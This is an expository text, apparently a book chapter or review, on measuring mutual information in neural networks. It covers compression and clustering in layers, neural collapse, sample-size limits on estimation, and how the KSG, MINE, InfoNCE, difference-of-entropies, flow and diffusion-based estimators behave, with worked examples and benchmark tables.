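| 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 bits |

At first the points spread out and the information rises to its maximum of 2 bits. Then the three inputs with the same label merge because the tanh flattens out near −1. The first merger happens after about 1,000 epochs and the second after about 10,000. The neuron ends up with 0.81 bits, exactly the entropy of the label, so it has lost only information that doesn't help predict the label.

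In a version of the 12-digit network with noise of 0.005, the information in the fifth layer also rose at first, until epoch 28, as the activations moved apart, then fell from around epoch 80 as they gathered in clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that pushed its weight matrices towards being orthonormal, which stops the neurons from saturating. The clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared apart from some early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed, which is more evidence that compression is not necessary for generalisation.

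Clustering also lowered the information in a network with no nonlinear functions, so saturation is not the only cause. Noisy ReLU networks showed almost no compression. Some inputs gathered at zero, but others kept moving outward along the positive axes, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Even in the experiments that linked compression to clustering, activations could cluster without much compression, depending on the amount of noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise in the tanh network from 0.005 to 0.01, the neurons still saturated and the activations still clustered, but the information hardly fell. The larger noise already made inputs with the same label hard to tell apart, so drawing them closer together removed little information. The remaining effect was the separation between clusters, which raises the information.

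### Neural collapse and a one-way bound

Activations often cluster by class at the end of training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the activation vectors of each class converge to their class mean while the means move as far apart as possible.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved that such clustering limits the superfluous information. They scale the activations so that the longest vector has length 1 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. If V is the average squared distance between a vector and its class mean, then

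I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2s²) nats

For V = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the layer can carry at most 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) of information about the input beyond what it carries about the label. They also showed that when weight decay is weak, neural collapse can occur long after the network fits its training data. This would explain a late compression phase without invoking the randomness of training batches.

The bound does not show that low information implies tight clusters, because a large s also makes the right-hand side small, no matter how scattered the classes are. Tight clusters also don't guarantee low information if the noise is small enough. With s = 0.01 and the same V, the bound is 7.2 bits.

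### Testing the inference on about 500 networks

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues set out to test whether low mutual information and tight clusters go together in trained networks. They measured clustering with a statistic from research on neural collapse:

NC = [1 / (c(c − 1))] Σ (Vᵢ + Vⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of classes i < j

Here c is the number of classes, μᵢ is the mean activation vector of class i, and Vᵢ is the average squared distance of that class's vectors from μᵢ. NC is small when the clusters are tight and far apart, so a smaller NC means stronger geometric compression.

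They start with a toy model in two dimensions. A network places the inputs of each class around a class centre with a spread of a in each direction, then adds noise with standard deviation s. The information about the input beyond the label is log₂(1 + a²/s²) bits, which is the formula for the Gaussian neuron counted once for each dimension. For two classes whose centres are 2 units apart, some values are:

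| Spread a | Noise s | I(X;T\|Y) | NC | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.7 bits | 0.5 | loose |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.005 | tight |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.7 bits | 0.00005 | tight |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 bits | 0.5 | loose |

All four combinations of high or low information with tight or loose clusters are possible. If the noise stays at 0.1 and the spread shrinks from 1 to 0.01, information and NC fall together, as they did in Goldfeld's networks. If the spread stays at 0.01 and the noise grows from 0.001 to 1, information falls while NC rises. The layer then has little information because the noise hides the differences between inputs, and the activations are scattered.

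The main study covers about 500 networks trained on five datasets, four of images and one of news articles. It uses seven architectures, one of which, DenseNet-121, appears in both halves of the study. All measurements come from the end of training.

In half of their experiments, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues trained networks that learn how much Gaussian noise to add for each input. The training objective balances accuracy against an upper bound on I(X;T|Y), and they varied the weight on accuracy from 2 to 1,000. The other half used Gaussian dropout with a fixed variance in each setup. An extra term in the objective encouraged tight clusters in some of these networks and discouraged them in others. For these networks, they estimated I(X;T) as the difference of two entropies, approximating each with a trained model.

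They ranked the networks within each setup, because the values have very different ranges in different setups, and then correlated the ranks across all setups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks with the most information also had the largest NC. On training data, the correlation between mutual information and NC was −0.75 for the bottleneck-trained networks and −0.46 for the dropout networks.

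The negative correlation means that networks with less information about their inputs tended to have looser clusters. If less information went with tighter clusters, the correlation would be positive, because low NC means tight clusters.

The correlation was even stronger on test data, at −0.83. The toy model offers an explanation for the bottleneck-trained networks. When accuracy has little weight in the objective, the network can reduce the information by adding more noise, which scatters the activations. As accuracy gains weight, the network becomes more accurate, forms tighter clusters and lets more information through.

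The dropout result is harder to explain this way, because the dropout variance did not change within a setup. But the noise often passed through further learned weights before it reached the measured layer, so its size there could still vary. The relationship is also less robust. With one setup left out, the correlation was −0.52 on training data but only −0.28 on test data.

In some dropout setups, the sign of the correlation reversed. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with two versions of the image classifier VGG11 that differ in one setting of the clustering term. The correlation was −0.54 where the networks underfitted, 0.27 where they generalised normally and 0.37 where they overfitted. So lower information went with tighter clusters in two of the three cases, but only weakly.

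They suggest that how well a network generalises may influence both quantities and so produce the correlation between them. Three setups are not enough to establish this conjecture. The overall correlations also depend on which networks were included, since the study deliberately used some that slightly underfitted or overfitted. A different selection could change the size of the correlations and possibly their sign. Still, the results show that low mutual information is not, in general, evidence of tight clusters.

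These results assume that the estimates rank the networks correctly. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues warn that estimates for high-dimensional activations can be very sensitive to the choice of estimator, and that their conclusions hold only for the ones they used. Both halves of the study gave a negative correlation, which is some reassurance because their estimates are likely to err in opposite directions. In one dropout setup, the researchers also tried two other estimators. One gave similar results apart from two outliers, and the other barely converged. NC avoids this problem because it is computed directly from distances between activations, so researchers can use it to measure whether a layer clusters its inputs.

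## How many samples an estimate needs

Even when the mutual information is finite, as it can be in a network with noisy layers, a researcher has to estimate it from a sample of inputs. Without strong assumptions about the data, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with both the number of neurons and the mutual information itself.

### Counting cells

The most direct way to estimate mutual information is to bin both variables and count the samples in each cell. A layer of ten neurons with ten bins each has 10¹⁰ cells. A million samples can occupy at most one cell in ten thousand, and adding an eleventh neuron multiplies the number of cells by ten.

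Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, put this in a general form. Let each coordinate of X and T vary over a range of width A, and let the finest detail in their joint density have width a. An accurate estimate then needs

N ≫ (A/a)^(K_X + K_T)

samples, where K_X and K_T are the numbers of coordinates. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Traditional methods often break down when the two variables have more than about ten dimensions in total, and a single MNIST image has 784 pixels.

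Too few samples make the estimate biased as well as imprecise. Suppose X and T each have 10¹⁰ equally likely values. Their mutual information is zero if they are independent, and 33.2 bits if each value of X always comes with its own value of T. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the chance that any value occurs twice is at most about 1%. In both cases the researcher almost certainly sees 10,000 pairs with no repeated values, and estimating the probabilities from the counts gives log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. A second sample of 10,000 pairs would almost certainly give the same wrong answer. Repeats become likely only at around 100,000 samples, the square root of the number of values, and the researcher can then check whether T repeats when X does.

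High mutual information is hard to estimate even between one-dimensional variables. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals contains X. Their mutual information I is log₂ n bits, so seeing every interval once takes at least n = 2^I samples, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. In the paper's tests of a range of estimators, the estimates from all of them levelled off at high true values.

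### The best possible method for discrete variables

To estimate the entropy of a discrete variable with k possible values, counting needs a number of samples proportional to k, while the best possible method needs a number proportional to k/ln k. For the mutual information between two such variables, Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) show in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* that counting needs a number proportional to k² and the best possible method a number proportional to k²/ln k.

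Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, give the error as well. Once n reaches the order of k/ln k, the best method's worst-case mean squared error for entropy is, up to a constant factor,

(k / (n ln k))² + (ln k)² / n

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from values the sample misses or rarely includes. The second is the variance. The bias is hard to remove because p ln p is very steep near p = 0, so small errors in a probability matter most there. The improved methods replace the function near 0 with a polynomial, which they can estimate without bias.

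Jiao and colleagues simulated seven variables with 200 values each and used estimates of mutual information to work out which variables were directly related. With their improved estimator, the reconstruction was perfect from soon after 5,000 samples, whereas with plain counting it kept failing until about 25,000. But the improvement only divides the number of samples needed by ln k, while k, the number of cells, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For the ten-neuron layer, ln k is 23, so the best method still needs hundreds of millions of samples to estimate the entropy of the cells. For twenty neurons it needs about 2 × 10¹⁸.

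### Noise does not remove the exponential

Noisy networks might seem easier to measure, because noise blurs fine detail and because the researcher knows more about them than about most data. A noisy layer is T = S + Z, where S is the vector of activations before the noise Z is added. The researcher can observe S directly and knows the distribution of Z.

Even so, Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy (2018) proved in *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* that no method escapes exponential growth in the worst case. To estimate the entropy of a layer of d neurons to within η, any method needs at least on the order of

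2^(γd) / (ηd)

samples. The number γ is positive and gets smaller as the noise gets larger.

To see why, imagine a tanh layer in which every neuron saturates, so that S always lies at one of the 2^d corners of a cube with coordinates −1 and 1. If the noise is small, the corners remain distinguishable, and the entropy of T is almost exactly the entropy of the choice of corner plus the known entropy of the noise. Estimating it then means estimating the entropy of a discrete variable with k = 2^d values, which takes on the order of k/ln k, or 2^d/d, samples. Larger noise makes neighbouring corners overlap, so the proof uses a smaller set of points that remain distinguishable, the codewords of an efficient code for sending messages over a noisy channel. The number of codewords still grows exponentially with d.

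Knowing the noise does help with precision. One can centre a Gaussian matching the noise on each observed S and compute the entropy of the resulting mixture. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, proved that with n samples in d dimensions, this method's error falls at least as fast as c^d/√n for some constant c. For general-purpose methods, the guaranteed rate is typically closer to n^(−1/d). In 20 dimensions, halving the error takes 4 times as many samples at the first rate and about a million times as many at the second.

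But the factor c^d soon dominates. For a billion samples and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the 2018 paper gives these upper bounds on the average error:

| Neurons | Error bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 nats |
| 5 | 0.018 nats |
| 10 | 0.87 nats |
| 12 | 4.0 nats |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the biggest tanh activation and twice the level that badly hurt the accuracy of the noisy MNIST networks. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.1, the method needs at least 2^(0.99d) samples for d neurons to avoid substantial bias in the worst case. For 50 neurons, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ samples.

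Real activations may need far fewer samples than the worst case. For one of their noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would take 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, because adding more did not change the results. That stability is reasonable evidence that the estimate is accurate, but it is not a guarantee. Resampling the data reveals an estimator's variance, but Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy point out that there is no such test for bias, so estimates can agree with one another and all be wrong.

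### What a sample can certify

The results so far concern the number of neurons or cells. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that depends on neither. Let B be any procedure that takes N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) and returns a number, intended as a lower bound on I(X;Y). Their theorem is:

*If B ≤ I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution of (X, Y), then for every distribution and every N ≥ 50, B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96.*

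B is a high-confidence bound because it meets the condition, and it is distribution-free because the condition must hold for every distribution. A procedure that meets the condition will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, even if the true mutual information is thousands of nats.

This is because a sample cannot rule out rare events that would make the true value much lower. A simpler result from the same paper shows why. Suppose the researcher knows the joint distribution p exactly and has to learn only the distribution q of independently paired values, from N samples. The mutual information is the divergence of p from q. Now replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every pair at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the logarithm of the ratio of p to the mixture is at most ln N, and so is the divergence.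 But at least a quarter of the time, N draws from the mixture include none from p, and then they look exactly like draws from q. A lower bound that is reliable for the mixture must therefore stay below ln N for q as well, however large the true divergence is.

The full theorem covers the usual situation, in which the researcher knows neither distribution. The proof goes through entropy:

1. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of X, so a guaranteed lower bound on I(X;Y) is also one on H(X). For continuous variables, the argument applies to binned versions.
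2. Take any distribution of X with a huge number of values and rank them from most to least likely. Leave the first mN² alone, for some number m, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the next mN². The altered distribution has only 2mN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2mN²).
3. Under both distributions, every value after the first mN² has a probability of at most 1/(mN²). By the calculation behind the birthday paradox, the chance that N samples contain any of these rare values twice is only about 1/(2m).
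4. Entropy does not depend on what the values are called, so one rare value that occurs once is as good as another. Unless a rare value repeats, samples from the two distributions look the same.
5. The guarantee must hold for the altered distribution, so B must nearly always stay below ln(2mN²) on its samples. It must then do so on samples from the original distribution too.

With m = 50, the limit is 2 ln N + 4.6 nats and holds with a probability of about 0.97. The factor of 2 and the square root in the example with 10¹⁰ values both arise because N samples start to contain repeats when there are about N² possible values.

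Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state the tighter limit of ln N for a researcher with samples from both p and q. They conclude that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. The two limits compare as follows:

| Samples | ln N | 2 ln N + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats (13.3 bits) | 23.4 nats (33.8 bits) |
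| 1 million | 13.8 nats (19.9 bits) | 32.6 nats (47.1 bits) |
| 1 billion | 20.7 nats (29.9 bits) | 46.4 nats (67.0 bits) |

Certifying 100 nats would take at least e^47.5 samples (about 4 × 10²⁰) under the main theorem and at least e^100 (about 3 × 10⁴³) under the tighter limit.

A layer can easily hold more than 100 nats about an image or a long text. The linear neuron with noise of 0.1 carried 3.3 bits about its input. A hundred such neurons with independent inputs would carry 333 bits (231 nats), and certifying that much information would take at least 10⁴⁹ samples. For text, McAllester and Stratos estimated that two news articles on related subjects share about 120 bits. If that is roughly right, a layer that preserved all of one article would hold more than 120 bits about it. Certifying even 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ samples.

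### What the theorem allows

A large estimate can still happen to be accurate, but the theorem rules out guaranteeing it. The 120-bit estimate is an example. McAllester and Stratos trained one language model to predict an article and another to predict it from the related article, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. They had 68,348 training pairs, and with that many the theorem allows a guarantee of at most 39 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, which should bring the true value near zero, the estimate was −2.4 bits.

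They also tried the method on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, and it estimated 104.2. The 384,000 training samples could be used to certify at most 31 nats. However, they used the true value, which is unavailable for a real network, to tune the settings of every estimator they compared.

Each model's loss on new data can be measured reliably, and it gives an upper bound on an entropy. Subtracting one upper bound from the other gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies. A model that predicts the articles much more accurately might exist, and nobody can prove from a sample that it doesn't.

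Assumptions about the distribution can also get around the theorem. If X and T are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information depends only on their correlations. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that these can be estimated reliably when there are many more samples than dimensions, so the number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with dimension. It can also help to assume that the two variables depend on each other only through a few underlying dimensions. Assuming smoothness alone is not enough, because the exponential lower bound for noisy layers still holds when the clean activations have a smooth distribution.

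Even for Gaussian variables, estimates of mutual information have a practical upper limit. For two variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. When I is high, a small error in ρ produces an error in I that is about e^(2I) times as large. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶, about as close to 1 as single precision can reliably distinguish, gives only 6.6 nats. They saw estimates level off near this value.

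### Why information about a label is easier to estimate

Small values of mutual information fall well below the theorem's limit. For ten equally common classes, I(T;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits or 2.3 nats. For 1,000 classes the maximum is 6.9 nats, and the theorem's limit is 12.8 nats with just 50 samples.

When one of the variables is a label, researchers can also obtain a useful lower bound without modelling the activations. They train a classifier on T and compare its predictions with the true labels on new data. By the data processing inequality, the predictions cannot carry more information about the label than T does. With ten classes, the table of predictions against labels has only 100 cells, however many neurons the layer has. For the MNIST network with 96.93% accuracy, the lower bound is about 3 bits and the maximum is 3.3, so I(T;Y) is known to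 within about 0.3 bits, apart from sampling error in the accuracy.

The same approach does not work for I(X;T), because the "label" would be the input itself, and nearly every image or text in a dataset occurs only once. A model might learn to pick the right input out of N candidates, but even if it always succeeded, this would show only that I(X;T) is at least ln N nats.

Estimating I(T;Y) can still take a number of samples exponential in the number of neurons if a researcher computes it from the entropy of the activations overall and within each class, as Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy propose for noisy networks. The classifier avoids this only because it gives a lower bound. When the classifier does badly, the layer may have lost the information about Y, or may hold it in a form the classifier did not find.

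Showing that the information is absent can take a very large sample. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) uses a result by Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel on telling zero mutual information from a value of at least ε. If T has k_T possible values and Y has k_Y, then in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, this takes at least on the order of

min( k_T^(3/4) k_Y^(1/4) / ε, k_T^(2/3) k_Y^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) )

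samples. For the layer with 10¹⁰ cells, a yes-or-no label and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 100 million. If the second variable also has 10¹⁰ values, as a binned input might, it is roughly 100 billion. Information about a label is therefore much easier to test for than information about the input, but it is far easier to show that a layer has it than that the layer has lost it.

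## How the main estimators work, what they cost and where they fail

Some estimators count neighbouring samples, some train a network to recognise true pairs, and others model the distributions themselves. All of them need the true mutual information to be finite, so for I(X;T) they suit noisy layers but not ordinary deterministic ones. They differ in how large their errors are and in whether they overestimate or underestimate.

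### Counting neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods replace fixed bins with distances between samples. The standard one is KSG, which takes its name from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. One could estimate the entropies of X, of T and of the pair from neighbour distances and combine the three results. But *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) points out that their biases probably wouldn't cancel. KSG therefore uses the same distance for all three. For each of the N samples, it does the following:

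1. Find the distance ε to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in T.
2. Count the samples whose X lies within ε, ignoring T. Call this number n_X.
3. Count the samples whose T lies within ε, ignoring X. Call this number n_T.

The estimate, in nats, is

I(X;T) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_T + 1)]

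where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose N is 10,000, k is 3, and a sample has 30 others within ε in X and 30 within ε in T. If the variables were independent, only about 0.09 samples would be close in both. Since three are, this sample contributes about 3.3 nats.

KSG needs no training, and its resolution is finest where the data are dense. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate was zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations, in every case they tried. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) explains that the method fixes k, the number of nearest neighbors, only in the joint space and in effect lets it vary from sample to sample in the two marginal spaces.

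The formula treats the density as roughly even inside the box that holds the k neighbours. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) contrast this case with strongly correlated data, which lie along a thin diagonal and leave most of the box empty. The distance to a neighbour then depends on how far apart the samples are along the diagonal, not on how thin the diagonal is, so the estimate is too low.

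The KSG estimate also has an upper limit. The k neighbours are within ε in both variables, so n_X and n_T are each at least k − 1, and at least one of them is k or more. Putting the smallest possible counts into the formula gives a maximum of ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is about ln N − 0.4 for k = 1. With 10,000 samples, KSG can't return more than 8.8 nats, whatever the true value.

### Training a critic

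A variational estimator trains a neural network, the critic, to give a high score f(x,t) to true pairs of inputs and activations and a low score to pairs that the researcher has shuffled. Any critic then yields a lower bound, known as the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

The averages run over true pairs and shuffled pairs. Multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by e^f and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives a joint distribution r, under which the critic's scores would be correct. The right-hand side equals the mutual information minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from r. A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound. The best critic outputs the pointwise mutual information of each pair, plus any constant, which makes the divergence zero.

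Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues built the estimator MINE on this bound in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018). At each step, MINE draws a batch of true pairs, shuffles one side to get false pairs, calculates both averages and adjusts the critic's weights to raise the bound. Taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the gradients, and Belghazi and colleagues reduced this bias with a moving average over batches. For two one-dimensional Gaussian variables, the estimates from both MINE and KSG were virtually indistinguishable from the true value. For 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINE was markedly more accurate than KSG.

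A related estimator, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), avoids the logarithm:

I(X;T) ≥ E_true[f] − E_shuffled[e^(f−1)]

Its gradients are unbiased, but the bound is never higher than MINE's for the same critic, because ln z is at most z/e. The two are the ends of a continuous family. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) writes the family with a ratio r(x,t) in place of e^f and a number β ≥ 0:

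E_true[ln r] − (β + 1) ln( (β + E_shuffled[r]) / (β + 1) )

At β = 0 this is the Donsker-Varadhan bound, and it loosens steadily towards the NWJ bound as β grows. Every member of the family still depends on an average over shuffled pairs, which causes most of the problems when mutual information is high.

### The InfoNCE ceiling

InfoNCE gives the critic a multiple-choice task. For each input in a batch of K, there are K candidate activation vectors, and only one of them belongs to that input. The estimate is

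I_NCE = E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln ( e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ) ]

The 1/K in the denominator can be taken out of the logarithm as ln K. What remains is the logarithm of the score of the right candidate divided by the total score of all K candidates. The right candidate is part of that total, so the fraction is at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0. Therefore

I_NCE ≤ ln K

With 1,024 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. A critic would reach this ceiling only if it always assigned probability 1 to the right candidate. The critic scores every input against every candidate, so a batch of 1,024 takes about a million evaluations. Doubling the number of candidates quadruples the evaluations and raises the ceiling by 1 bit. Reaching 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ candidates.

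InfoNCE's ceiling doesn't matter if the true mutual information is known to be small. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the ceiling in the same way but applies InfoNCE to physical systems whose mutual information is at most a few bits.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) compared the bounds on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, using the best possible critic to rule out training as a source of error. InfoNCE had low variance, but once it reached its ceiling, its error grew as fast as the true value. NWJ had no bias, but its variance was high for large values and small batches. A blend of the two sometimes had a smaller mean squared error than either.

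### Why MINE is erratic at high values

Suppose X takes one of 22,026 equally likely values and T is a copy of it, so their mutual information is 10 nats. For the best critic f, e^f is 22,026 for a matching pair and zero for any other pair. One shuffled pair in 22,026 matches, so the average of e^f over all shuffled pairs is exactly 1.

About 98% of batches of 512 shuffled pairs contain no match. The batch average is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the estimate is infinite. In practice, a trained critic can't output minus infinity, so the estimate would be finite but far too high. If one pair matches, the average is 43 and the estimate is 10 − ln 43 = 6.2 nats, far below the true value of 10.

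Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that this problem is general. With the best critic, e^f is the ratio of a pair's true probability to its probability if the variables were independent. Over shuffled pairs, the average of the squared ratio equals the average of the ratio itself over true pairs. That average is at least e^I, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. So for N shuffled pairs, the variance of the batch average is at least

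(e^I − 1) / N

For 512 pairs, this is 43 at 10 nats and about 950,000 at 20 nats, while the quantity being averaged has a mean of 1. A better critic wouldn't help because the calculation already uses the best possible one.

Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to show that a moderate number of samples was enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. It applied a standard inequality to the critic's output instead of to the exponential of that output. After the correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can give.

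Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits e^f to a range between e^(−τ) and e^τ before averaging. *Learning Channel Capacity with Neural Mutual Information Estimator* (2023) notes that τ trades variance for bias. A small τ makes the estimate vary less but moves it further from the true value on average. The estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Song and Ermon also proposed tests that don't require knowing the true value, so they can be used on real data. An estimator should give zero for independent variables and respect the data processing inequality. If two independent pairs of variables are joined into one larger pair, the estimate should also equal the sum of the two separate estimates. None of the approaches they tried passed all three tests. Critic-based estimators failed the addition test when the mutual information was large. Generative estimators, which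 model the distributions, failed the independence and data processing tests when it was small. They concluded that the practical success of training methods based on these estimators might have little to do with mutual information.

### What a low lower bound means

Suppose a critic gives 3 nats for one layer and 2 nats for the next. The true values could be 3 and 2, or 50 and 50. The bound may have dropped because the second layer lost information, because the critic was too small or trained too briefly, or because the second layer holds the same information in a form the critic finds harder to learn. If the estimates were 2 nats and then 3, the first bound would have to be loose or the second estimate too high, because the data processing inequality says a later layer can't have more information than an earlier one.

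A lower bound on mutual information is informative only when it is high, and even a high estimate can be wrong. The bound holds for exact averages, but researchers estimate those averages from a finite sample, and MINE's estimate can be well above the true value. McAllester and Stratos proved that a lower bound certified from samples can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples.

### Difference of entropies and normalizing flows

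Generative estimators drop the guarantee of a lower bound. The difference-of-entropies method is the one that McAllester and Stratos used on news articles, here with one model for T alone and another for T given X:

I(X;T) ≈ loss of q(t) − loss of q(t|x)

Each loss is a simple average with no exponential inside it, so estimates of it converge quickly as samples are added. If the loss on any one sample can't exceed 1,000 nats, a million new samples are enough to estimate the average to within 1.4 nats with 95% probability, even if the entropy is hundreds of nats.

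McAllester and Stratos compared this method with critics on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using 128 samples at each training step. The estimates, in nats, were:

| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed ln 128 = 4.85. The figures for MINE and NWJ come from the best run of each, and McAllester and Stratos report that both were highly unstable. The models in the last column had an easier task because they were Gaussian, like the data. However, logistic models did equally well, even though their distribution didn't match the data's.

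The method trains its two models separately, so their errors may not cancel. It gave 54.7 bits for English sentences and their German translations, but −2.6 bits for shuffled sentence pairs, and mutual information can't be negative. An error of this size is small next to 54.7 bits, but a layer can carry at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no label. Foresti and colleagues describe the same problem for methods that model X, T and the pair separately. The model of the pair implies a distribution for X alone that usually disagrees with the separate model of X. Using one network for all the distributions reduces the mismatch but doesn't guarantee that they agree.

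Normalizing flows take advantage of the invariance of mutual information. A flow is an invertible network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. One flow transforms X and another transforms T, so the mutual information stays the same. If the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, it follows directly from their covariance matrices:

I(X;T) = ½ ln( det Σ_X det Σ_T / det Σ_XT )

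This works even in high dimensions and when the mutual information is high, provided the joint distribution is Gaussian. Making each variable Gaussian does not ensure that. For example, let X be a standard Gaussian variable and let T be either X or −X, depending on a coin flip. Both are already Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero nats. But the true value is infinite, because T determines X except for its sign.

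One can also fit a more flexible model than a single Gaussian. If the model's distributions for X and T are the marginals of its joint distribution, the error in the mutual information is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true joint distribution from the model's. But mutual information is harder to calculate from more flexible models. Foresti and colleagues think the need to choose a narrow family of models limits the use of flows on real data.

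### Diffusion-based estimation

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn how to undo noise. The estimator MINDE uses them to measure mutual information. Add Gaussian noise of variance v to T and call the result T_v. A network learns the score s(T_v), the direction in which the probability density rises fastest and how steeply it does so. The same network also learns the score when it has X as an extra input, s(T_v|X). If X says nothing about T, the two scores are equal. If it does, they differ, and adding up the squared difference over all noise levels gives the mutual information:

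I(X;T) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E‖s(T_v|X) − s(T_v)‖² dv

For two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the calculation can be done by hand. Given X, the variance of T falls from 1 to 1 − ρ², and the average squared difference between the scores is

1/(1 − ρ² + v) − 1/(1 + v)

Half the integral of this is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), the correct value.

The formula has no ceiling and no average over shuffled pairs, but it is hard to apply at the lowest noise levels. Without noise, the slope of the conditional score in this example is 1/(1 − ρ²), which equals e^(2I), or about 22,000 at 5 nats. The network has to learn this steep function from samples, and in practice the integral starts at a small positive v. For a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, starting at v = 0.0001 gives only 4.6 nats, while the true value is 10. Foresti and colleagues describe this loss as a bias in MINDE that earlier work had overlooked.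 They show that starting closer to zero recovers more of the information but requires more samples.

The version of MINDE described above, MINDE-C, adds noise to one variable and conditions on the other. The other version, MINDE-J, adds noise to both. A newer method, InfoBridge, uses random paths with fixed endpoints and compares their average direction of movement, or drift. Its expression for the mutual information is exact, so errors come only from learning the drifts.

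### The July 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues tested two nearest-neighbour methods (KSG and WKL), three critic-based ones (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and two diffusion-based ones (MINDE-C and MINDE-J) on data with known mutual information. Two members of the team, Franzese and Michiardi, had worked on MINDE, and a third, Butakov, had worked on a flow method and InfoBridge. The team did not test flow methods or InfoBridge, and MINDE often performed poorly.

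Some tests of estimators start with simple variables whose mutual information has a known formula, then apply an invertible transformation to each variable separately, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Others use real images, for instance by picking a digit from 0 to 9 at random and drawing two different MNIST images of it. If each image clearly shows its digit and the images have nothing else in common, their mutual information is exactly ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

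They found "no universal winner". These are the average estimates for Gaussian variables, from 100,000 samples and with 2 nats of information per dimension:

| Dimensions of each variable | True value (nats) | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 99.58 |

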